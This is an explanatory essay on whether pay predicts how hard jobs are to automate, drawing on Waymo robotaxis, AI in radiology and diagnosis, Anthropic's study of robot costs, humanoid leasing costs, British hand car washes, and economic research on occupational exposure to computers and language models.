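Low pay doesn't reliably mean that a job is hard for machines, or high pay that it is easy. Taxi drivers in the United States earn a median of around $17 or $18 an hour, roughly the same as care aides, for work that consists mostly of seeing and moving. Yet driverless cars now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Radiologists are among the best-paid doctors and spend much of their time looking at X-rays and other scans on a screen, but employers still can't find enough of them.

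### From the desert to city streets

Progress was still slow 25 years after the Stanford Cart's trials. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entry got about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course.

Google began its own self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that Waymo's tests on public roads started more than 15 years ago, and that there was little reason to doubt the technology would eventually work. He argues that governments had plenty of time to plan for the drivers who stood to lose work, but wasted it.

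Some competitors dropped out. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise, owned by General Motors, launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but took its fleet off the streets after mishandling an accident in 2023.

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week within two years (Oh, 2026). It was operating in 11 US cities in April 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and in 15 by October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The number of rides has grown more slowly than the number of cities. In early November, Sacra, a research site for investors, still put the total at "more than 500,000" a week, with about 4,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) described a target twice as high. By comparison, Uber handled about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, including deliveries,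 or more than 200 million a week.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But from July to September, Waymo drove 47.9% of its miles in the state without a passenger. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million. Much of that loss may have come from expansion and other businesses, so it doesn't show whether a driverless taxi costs less than a driver's pay, a comparison Anthropic makes in its study of robots.

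### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving passenger cars in the same cities. The last two columns show the crash rates multiplied by the whole distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's approximate total | Expected with human drivers |
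|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

These are Waymo's own figures, but the crash reports behind them are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. Quartz (2026) adds that the research has been peer reviewed. The size of the reduction depends partly on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

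The biggest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only about half. A self-driving car can avoid pulling out in front of a lorry, but it can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

We can't yet learn much about deaths from these figures. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths if average drivers had covered Waymo's whole distance. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

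### Maps, remote staff and limits on where cars go

Waymo's cars can't drive everywhere. Before a launch, people drive the streets to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car then doesn't have to work out a junction's layout from scratch, and mainly has to deal with whatever is moving or has changed. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that, for its planned service there, Waymo was to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel.

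The permitted area grows piece by piece. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that let riders in Nashville reach the zoo for the first time. Each kind of road also needs its own approval. When the Dallas service opened to everyone in August 2026, the cars were not yet taking passengers on freeways or to the airport, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer.

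When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, the car sends a request to a remote employee, who might confirm that a lane is closed. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these employees work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They advise the car but don't steer it. Only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

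Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo 2026). That comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver would spend about 15 minutes on a four-mile city trip, so Waymo has removed most of the driving labour. In California the cars stopped for remote help about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides.

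A small remote team is enough only if the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the state regulator that this was "a novel challenge" for its fleet. Its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many asked for confirmation, and requests arrived faster than people could answer them. If 1,000 cars request help at once and each request takes two minutes, 70 employees need nearly half an hour to answer them all, while the waiting cars block the road.

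Remote advice can also be wrong. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office concluded that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

### Why driving came before housework

A car is far easier to control than a pair of hands. Steering and speed determine almost everything it does, while a humanlike robot hand can have 20 or more joints to coordinate. A car also has more room for error. An American traffic lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car is about two, which leaves about 80 centimetres on each side. A gripper that closes one centimetre too high can miss a bowl.

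A driver tries to avoid touching anything except the road. A self-driving car has to detect where a pedestrian is and predict where she is likely to walk, but it doesn't need to estimate her weight or how her coat will fold if someone pulls the sleeve. In Du and colleagues' study of robot arms, the most common failures happened at the moment of contact, which a taxi is meant to avoid. A car in difficulty can also usually brake. Stopping in traffic carries some risk, but a robot makes things worse if it stops halfway through lifting a person.

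Driving data is unusually complete and plentiful. A car with cameras can record the view along with the movements of the steering wheel and pedals, so each mile a person drives is a full demonstration of what to do in that situation, unlike a video of someone folding clothes. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's driverless miles represent 13.6 million hours, nearly 700 times the 20,000 hours of open recordings behind InternW0-Δ. Not every mile is useful for training, but that many miles include a great many unusual junctions.

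Public roads, unlike kitchens, are also standardised with rules, painted lines and signs, which cities introduced for human drivers long before anyone tried to automate driving.

Taxis therefore count against the broad version of Moravec's paradox, in which perception and movement are hard for machines. They fit the narrower version, because they move through untidy places without handling anything there. Even the broad version looks partly right given how long driving took. About 39 years passed between the first full chess program and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, and about 41 between the Cart's trials and Waymo's public service. By that very rough measure, driving was about as hard as chess, which is strange if chess is supposed to be easy for machines and driving hard.

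Taxi drivers' pay does not reflect how hard their job is to automate. Most adults can drive, just as most can help someone dress, so taxi drivers and care workers earn about the same, even though the machines to do their jobs are decades apart in development.

### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

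He had good reasons. The breakthrough in image recognition was four years old, and hospitals had archives of digital scans, each with a radiologist's report attached, that could serve as training examples. The software has since improved. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and that some draft a first interpretation.

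In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, with about 80,000 Swedish women. Under the usual practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk, and most scans then went to only one radiologist. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual practice. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, though at least one still read every scan.

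General-purpose models started further behind. On *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases from September 2025, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis 30% of the time, trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones probably do better.

Radiologists' average pay, meanwhile, reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and demand for them was still growing. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology that year. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, they would have had almost no newly qualified radiologists from the early 2020s onwards. Hinton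 told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The imaging technicians who run the scanners are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage at 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. Technicians help patients onto the table and position a sore shoulder for the X-ray, which is much closer to an aide's work than to a radiologist's.

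### Reading a scan and being a radiologist

Hinton's forecast was about reading images, which is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also discuss results with other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, teach, and carry out procedures such as guiding a needle into a lump. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital would still need 64% of its radiologists' hours.

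In practice, software doesn't save all the reading time either, partly because of rare conditions. Suppose a program is excellent at the findings that account for 98% of scans and useless at the rest. In a department that handles 200 scans a day, the rest is about four scans, and unless the program can reliably pick those out, somebody has to look at all 200.

False alarms take time as well. If ten scans in 1,000 show a disease, and a program catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy scans, about 50 of its 59 alarms are false. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the false detections from the true ones.

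People are poor at catching a program's mistakes when they only skim its conclusions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82% to less than 50%. Wu argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, which means hospitals have to keep training people to read scans that software could read.

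Law and liability keep a doctor involved even where the software is accurate. Regulators have approved most of these programs as aids to a doctor, who signs the report and whose insurer pays if a missed tumour leads to a lawsuit. A company that sold a program to work alone would have to accept that risk itself. Waymo accepted it for driving, and regulators allowed it to run cars without a human driver. It also helped that a taxi driver's job is nearly all driving, though passengers might miss having someone to lift their suitcases.

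Finally, faster and cheaper results encourage doctors to order scans in less urgent cases, so AI can increase the number of scans that need reading. Suppose ten radiologists divide their time as in the study Mousa cites, and AI halves the time they spend on reading. If their other duties grow in step with the number of scans, each scan then takes 18% less of a radiologist's time, and the hospital needs only 8.2 radiologists for the same number of scans. But if doctors order 4% more scans each year, all ten are busy again after five years. Because the number of training posts limits the supply of radiologists, extra demand mostly raises their pay.

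### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

A scan is usually one step towards a diagnosis, and Microsoft has tested AI on the whole process. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which Microsoft AI published in October 2026 alongside a paper in *Science*, compares generalist physicians with a system called MAI-DxO. Both worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests to gather the facts before settling on a diagnosis. In a version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model played several doctors, including one who kept a list of likely diseases and another who argued against the leading theory.

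| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the journal's cases, but they were generalists, and in a hospital they would send many such patients to a specialist. A team of specialists would be a fairer comparison for the hardest cases and would presumably score higher than 36%. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary medicine, and the physicians were wrong on about half of them and the AI on a fifth.

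The physicians did 11 points worse on the journal's cases than on the emergency ones, while MAI-DxO did slightly better on them. Editors choose the journal's cases because they puzzle doctors, but here too, the tasks that were harder for people seem to have been no harder for the machine.

Simulated patients give clear answers and remember which pills they took. Nobody in the study had to feel a swollen abdomen or persuade a frightened man to accept a test. A system that diagnoses better than a generalist could still save lives, and it would be a mistake to withhold it because it can't do those things. But, as with scans, a hospital that bought the system would still need doctors.

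Reading scans fits the idea that well-paid skills are comparatively easy for machines, but the radiologist's job as a whole is a counterexample. Machines have made progress at reading scans, which goes against the broad version of the paradox because the task is perception. It fits the idea about pay because telling a tumour from a blood vessel takes years of training, which makes the skill scarce and expensive. The whole job is also highly paid, yet people still do it, largely because of law, liability and the radiologist's other duties, which we cannot infer from evolution or the wage.

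The distinction also affects any score that weights tasks by pay. If each hour of a radiologist's work counts equally, reading makes up 36% of $571,000, or about $206,000 a year. A machine that did all the reading would be credited with that amount for each radiologist, even though most of the hospital's radiologists would still be at work. A machine that did all of a taxi driver's work, which took engineers decades to build, would be credited with about $36,000 for each driver.

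## Packing, dishwashing and car washing: when a machine costs less than a worker

Even when a machine can do a whole job, an employer gains from buying it only if it produces each unit of output for less than a worker does. If the machine costs *c* an hour and produces *m* units in that time, while a worker costs *w* an hour and produces *p*, the machine is cheaper when *c*/*m* is less than *w*/*p*.

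Figure's towel-folding humanoid costs about $18 for each hour of human work it replaces. By this rule, it could pay for itself in a city where laundry workers cost $25 an hour but not in one where they cost $15. The robot would fold towels equally well in both cities, but a visitor who saw none in the second might wrongly conclude that robots can't fold towels.

Economists build this rule into their models. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) distinguishes the tasks that firms could automate if it were profitable from those they do automate at current wages and machine prices. When labour is cheap, firms can end up automating far fewer tasks than they could.

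The same thing happens in desk work. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, reports that AI is now far cheaper than human programmers, but that people remain competitive in call centres and data entry. Copying data is one of the easier tasks for a computer, so the reason in data entry is more likely to be low pay than technical difficulty.

### Anthropic's study of 19,000 tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the rule to the whole US economy. Its model Claude judged where today's robots could do each of about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations. The four possible answers were nowhere, only in a space built for robots (such as an assembly line), in an orderly place shared with people (such as a warehouse), or even in an unpredictable place (such as a street).

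Physical tasks take up 46% of working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a South Korean news report on the study. About two-thirds of the work robots can do is in spaces built for robots, according to *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's newsletter. Together these figures give the following approximate split.

| Kind of work | Share of US working hours |
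|---|---|
| Physical, possible for robots in spaces built for them | 23% |
| Physical, possible for robots in warehouses, streets and similar places | 11% |
| Physical, not possible for robots | 12% |
| Not physical | 54% |

Most of the 34% that robots can do therefore depends on employers rebuilding the workplace first. This helps reconcile the study with Rivière and Denain's finding that robots for getting around, such as food delivery robots, were in commercial use, while robots for most industrial and household tasks were not.

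Claude then estimated the annual cost of using robots to match a person's output. The costs include purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, according to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article about the study. Robots came out cheaper than people for 0.3% of working hours, less than a hundredth of the work they can do.

Packing is one of the few jobs in which robots already cost less than people. 최 reports that robots can do 97% of it. Press accounts of the study put a packer at about $49,000 a year and the equivalent robots at about $45,400. According to the same accounts, robots can do all of a dishwasher's work, but at more than three times the cost of people. For welding, robots cost about five times as much as people. Robots can make the weld itself, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result.

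| Job | Robots' cost relative to people's | Fall in cost needed to break even | Time needed at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 0.93 times | None | None |
| Dishwashing | More than 3 times | More than 67% | More than 36 years |
| Welding and the tasks around it | About 5 times | About 80% | About 53 years |

Almost all of this depends on Claude's judgement. 中村 notes that Anthropic used Claude to estimate working time, robots' abilities and costs, and that it sometimes inferred an ability from a similar task. A model can apply one standard to 19,000 tasks, which would take a panel of roboticists a very long time. But its errors may all lean the same way, and then averaging over many tasks won't cancel them out. If Claude underestimates how much supervision robots need, it will probably do so for both kitchens and car factories.

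Errors of that kind could easily overturn the result for packing, where an 8% increase in the robots' cost would eliminate the saving. The 0.3% figure is less sensitive to such errors. 최 reports that a further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the share only to 0.8%, so even if Claude had overestimated every cost by a quarter, robots would still be cheaper for less than 1% of work. The 34% figure is harder to trust, because it is the sum of thousands of judgements about what robots could do in workplaces that mostly don't exist yet.

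### Forty years at 3% a year

Anthropic projected that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks if their prices keep falling at the past rate of about 3% a year. After 40 years at that rate, prices would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of today's level, which agrees with the 70% fall that Palihapitiya reports as necessary. It also follows that, for at least two-thirds of the work robots can do now, they cost more than 3.3 times as much as people.

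The projection holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot prices fell by 3%, robots would cost less than workers in about 30 years. Automation could also push wages down. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, skilled workers who lose tasks to machines can compete for less skilled work, which lowers pay for that work. If AI pushed enough office workers into restaurant kitchens, human dishwashers would become cheaper to employ, and dishwashing robots would be harder to sell. In the model, automation raises the total wage bill in the long run, though the workers it displaces can still earn less.

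Past prices may also be a poor guide to the future. In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast and robots reach 10% of work around 2040, which would require costs to fall by an average of about 8% a year from 2026. Since the study measures cost per unit of work, a robot can become cheaper by working faster or needing less help, even if its price stays the same.

Palihapitiya reports a claim by the robot maker Figure that adding videos of people to its training data raised the share of tasks its robot fully finished from 9% to 56%, in 30 homes the robot had never seen. If each attempt took as long as before, the cost per finished task would fall by 84%, more than it would in 40 years at the historical rate. The real saving would be smaller, because somebody would still have to deal with the other 44% of tasks. But improvements of this size are the best reason to think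 that 40 years is too long an estimate.

A lower price would not remove the other obstacles Anthropic lists: regulation, customers' preferences and what robots are able to do. Anthropic found that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that rate, it would take about 34 years for them to become able to do half of the physical work they cannot do now.

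### Two dollars an hour, or fifty-one

Other estimates of a robot's cost vary widely. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, compares several. The $2 figure comes from the consultancy Roland Berger and covers energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

JPMorgan estimates that a humanoid robot costs $10 to $12 an hour and that matching one person takes about two of them, so replacing an hour of human work would cost $20 to $24. Figures above $35 come from early industrial sites, where robots often stand idle and people supervise them closely. Those figures reflect the first customers' costs and exclude any savings from keeping the robots busier.

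The most detailed public figures come from Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves plastic tubs around warehouses. The company had to disclose its finances to US regulators before a merger. Minevich reports that Agility assumed its next robot would cost about $400,000 over five years, or $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Agility put the cost of a worker at about $30 an hour, so the robot would have to run nearly 2,700 hours a year to break even.

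Leasing a Digit costs more. Rojas (2026, *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*) gives the terms as about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee, or $107,000 a year if the customer spreads the fee over five years. The last column of the table applies JPMorgan's estimate that two humanoids do the work of one person. The worker in Agility's comparison costs $30.50 an hour with benefits.

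| Hours of use a week | Cost per robot hour | Cost of replacing one hour of human work with two robot hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $103 |
| 68 | $30 | $61 |
| 120 | $17 | $34 |

Agility's comparison assumes that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person, but the company hasn't published how many tubs Digit moves. At 120 hours a week, Digit would have to work at least 56% as fast as a person for the lease to break even. The current price may not last. Agility had net sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million, so customers may be paying less than it costs to develop, build and support the robots.

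Robots' need for long hours probably helps explain why packing is more automated than dishwashing. A big warehouse can pack boxes day and night, whereas most restaurants have a rush of dirty plates after lunch and another after dinner. A robot that works four hours a day has to recover its whole cost from those hours, while the restaurant can pay a part-time dishwasher for only the hours it needs.

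Warehouses can also use single-purpose machines that don't need a humanlike body. Symbotic had revenue of about $2.8 billion from its automated warehouse systems through September, according to Palihapitiya.

### Hand car washing in Britain

Cheap labour can even displace a machine that has worked well for decades. By the 1990s, British drivers commonly washed their cars in machines with rotating brushes at filling stations. According to trade figures, there were about 9,000 of these machines in 2000 and about 4,200 in 2015. Over the same period, teams of people with sponges and pressure washers set up in car parks and on disused forecourts. In 2018 Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee put the number of hand car washes at between 10,000 and 20,000.

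More people became willing to wash cars cheaply, many of them from Eastern Europe after the European Union expanded in 2004. The machines were no worse at the job than before. Some employers also broke the law. The committee heard evidence of workers earning less than the minimum wage and of businesses letting dirty water run into drains meant for rain.

In an invented example, five people wash ten cars an hour. At £8 an hour each, labour costs £4 a car, and an employer who illegally pays £4 an hour cuts that to £2. A machine costs £30,000 a year to own and maintain, plus £1 a car for water and electricity. If it washes 10,000 cars a year, each wash costs £4, the same as the legal hand wash. If half the customers leave for a cheaper hand wash, the machine's cost rises to £7 a car. Cutting the price to win them back would lose money, so the owner shuts the machine down when it next needs an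 expensive repair.

The decline in car-wash machines had other causes besides wages. The number of filling stations in Britain fell from about 13,000 to about 8,500 in the same years. If car-wash machines had disappeared at the same rate, about 5,900 would have been left in 2015, so station closures could account for up to two-thirds of the decline. The actual share was probably smaller, because many of the stations that closed were small and had no machine. Some drivers also prefer a hand wash because people clean the inside of the car and reach places that brushes miss.

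Even so, car washing shows that who does a job can be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Someone who saw people washing cars by hand in British car parks in 2015, without knowing the history, might have grouped car washing with care work as a low-paid manual job that machines could not yet do.

### Why low pay can discourage invention

Cheap labour affects which machines people invent as well as which ones they buy. An inventor can't charge more for a machine than it saves the buyer. A machine that replaces 2,000 hours of work a year for five years is worth at most $160,000 if the worker costs $16 an hour, and at most $650,000 if the worker costs $65, which is roughly a software developer's pay. The price has to cover materials and years of research, so the research may not be worth starting if the most a buyer would pay is low.

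Low-paid work can still be worth automating if enough people do it. Care aides in the United States earn over $100 billion a year in total, even though many work part-time. A company that could automate a tenth of that work would have a large business, but it would have to build hundreds of thousands of robots. 中村 contrasts robots, which a company has to make, install and maintain one at a time, with software, which it can copy and distribute widely. Low pay is therefore a bigger deterrent to building a robot than to writing a program.

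Patents offer some evidence that higher wages encourage automation. The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues studied companies that invent machinery and sell it in several countries. Each 1% rise in the wages of low-skilled workers in a company's markets led the company to file roughly 2% to 5% more automation patents. Most of these inventions were for factories, so the effect may be larger or smaller in kitchens or care homes.

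Low wages have not kept investors away from robots recently. Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited by Palihapitiya. Many of these investors are betting on a general-purpose robot that could do hundreds of low-paid jobs, which would spread the cost of research over all of them. A company developing a machine only for washing dishes would have to recover its research costs from that one job.

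Over decades, wages can affect how much work engineers put into making a machine possible and reliable, as well as whether it is affordable. Robots may lag behind office software partly because, for most of the past half-century, employers stood to gain less from a better way to wash dishes than from a better way to keep accounts.

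## Pay and exposure to automation across all occupations

Low wages can keep a machine out of a particular job, but whether better-paid work is generally easier to automate depends on the technology. In the United States, office computers mainly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale. Language models are most useful in desk jobs, which tend to pay well, while robots are better suited to low-paid work. Researchers usually study this by scoring each occupation for its exposure to a technology and comparing the scores with pay.

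### Computers and the middle of the pay scale

For most of their history, computers did only what a programmer had written instructions for. A programmer could automate payroll by writing down the rules that a payroll clerk followed. Many people can break an egg over the edge of a bowl or recognise a bird from a glimpse, but nobody can write down the rules for doing so. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) names this obstacle after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell.

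In 2003, the labour economist David Autor, with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, defined a task as routine if people could state a complete set of rules for it, as with bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work. They divided other tasks into abstract ones, such as solving problems and persuading people, and manual ones that required adaptability, such as cleaning and home care. Abstract work is mostly well paid and manual service work mostly badly paid, with routine work in between. Because computers can follow explicit rules, cheaper computing should have eliminated mainly middle-paid jobs.

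Employment shifted away from middle-wage occupations, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Autor reports that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage occupations lost share in all 16 European countries for which he gives figures.

Computers weren't the only cause. Autor also lists foreign trade, weaker unions and a weaker minimum wage, and says their effects are hard to separate. The timing is also a problem for the computer explanation. CEPR's *David Autor Discovers the Rebirth of Middle Skill Jobs* (2014), a commentary from an American think tank, argues that polarisation stopped around 2000 and that most job growth since then had been in low-paid work. If computers were replacing only routine work, it is hard to see why well-paid jobs would also have lost share.

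Autor treats Polanyi's paradox and Moravec's as two names for the same phenomenon. He prefers Polanyi's because it also explains why formal reasoning was easy to automate. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit rules, which programmers could copy, but evolved the ability to walk and talk without needing to state any rules.

The two ideas have different implications for well-paid work, much of which is abstract but has no complete rules. Autor's examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly include writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. On Moravec's account, these skills should be comparatively easy for machines because they are recent, but for a programmer who needs rules, they are as hard to automate as breaking an egg. Language models can now write persuasive paragraphs because they learn from examples instead of rules, an approach that Autor described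 in 2014 as computer scientists' way around the problem.

### Why low pay can keep machines out

Jobs at the bottom of the pay scale may have survived because employers could pay the people doing them so little. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) built a mathematical model in which workers and machines compete for tasks of varying complexity. People keep the simplest task if the least skilled workers cost less than a machine for the same output. An employer deciding whether to buy a packing robot makes the same comparison, but in the model the wage depends on how many people compete for the work and which tasks machines already do.

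Suppose a machine costs $18 an hour. It cleans as fast as a cleaner and processes forms as fast as a clerk, but it takes ten hours to do what a manager does in one.

| Job | Hourly wage | Machine's cost for the same output | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $15 | $18 | Person |
| Clerk | $25 | $18 | Machine |
| Manager | $70 | $180 | Person |

Only the clerk loses work, although the machine is just as good at cleaning. The machine would also become cheaper than the cleaner if the minimum wage were $20 or if the machine's cost fell to $12 an hour. The manager would keep the job in both cases. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that automation can begin with tasks of medium complexity, as it does here, and spread to all the simpler tasks as machines get cheaper. They cite a study of American farms, which replaced workers with machines after the government ended a programme that had brought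 in about half a million Mexican labourers.

Job polarisation is therefore weaker evidence for either paradox than it seems. Cleaners may have kept their jobs because cleaning is hard to automate, because their wages are low, or both, and employment figures alone can't distinguish these explanations. The model also simplifies work a great deal. One of its examples places tasks on a single scale from manual to abstract, which leaves no obvious place for a surgeon, who needs a lot of both kinds of skill.

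### Frey and Osborne put low-paid jobs most at risk

By the early 2010s, self-driving cars had shown that computers could do more than follow written rules. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, tried to estimate which jobs machine learning and mobile robots could take over. They started with 70 occupations they felt confident about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and 0 if it could not.

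They then described every occupation by nine ratings from O*NET. The ratings covered three things they expected to hold machines back:

- perception and manipulation, including finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- creativity, including originality
- social skill, including negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

Frey and Osborne trained an algorithm on the ratings and labels for 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at risk, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs they covered. Well-paid occupations had much lower probabilities than badly paid ones.

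The main weakness is that all the results depend on the 70 labels. To check the algorithm, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested whether it could reproduce their labels for the other half. Passing that test shows their judgements were consistent, but they could have been consistently wrong about which jobs would be hard for machines. They also asked only whether a machine could do the work, not how much the machine would cost.

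Two of their three obstacles to automation have since shrunk. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, and noted that chatbots could not pass for people even in typed conversation. Image generators and language models have made both judgements out of date, at least for producing pictures and holding a conversation. The third obstacle, dexterity, has shrunk less. Well-paid jobs tend to involve more originality, negotiation and persuasion than badly paid ones, so a machine that is good at these will be most useful higher up the pay scale. That would explain much of why later researchers found the opposite pattern.

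### Patents, expert ratings and recorded use

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) used patents instead of expert judgement to measure each occupation's exposure to a technology. An occupation scored higher the more the wording of its tasks overlapped with the wording of patents for that technology. If the patents often mention detecting cracks, an inspector who detects cracks gets a high score. He found that low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

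Because Webb applied the same method to all three technologies, his results are good evidence that the relationship between pay and exposure depends on the technology. But a patent shows only that someone thought an idea was worth protecting, not that the machine works or costs less than a worker. The AI patents he studied also predate modern language models.

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere published *GPTs are GPTs*, which rated exposure to language models directly. People and GPT-4 scored each O*NET task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models would affect at least some of the work of 80% of US workers and at least half of the work of 19%, and found that exposure rose with pay.

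These ratings are forecasts, and they describe the language models of early 2023. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) instead studied how people used a chatbot, drawing on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. An occupation scored highly if people often used Copilot for the kinds of activity that occupation involves, and if Copilot completed those activities and could handle a good part of the work. The scores matched Eloundou and colleagues' ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.73.

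Their correlation with pay was only 0.13, which means that pay accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Some individual groups help explain this:

| Occupational group | Copilot score |
|---|---|
| Retail sales workers | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |
| Building cleaning and pest control workers | 0.08 |
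| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

The scores only partly fit the idea that low-paid work is harder for AI. Cleaners and aides score low, but shop workers score as high as programmers, and executives score only a little higher than cleaners.

Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have found a stronger link partly because they didn't weight occupations by size. Without weights, America's 2,000 or so mathematicians count as much as its 1.7 million software developers. With weights, the millions of people in retail sales, who combine low pay with a high score, lower the correlation. The Copilot scores are also limited because they come from a free consumer chatbot in 2024, so they would miss much of the work that programmers and other professionals now hand to AI agents.

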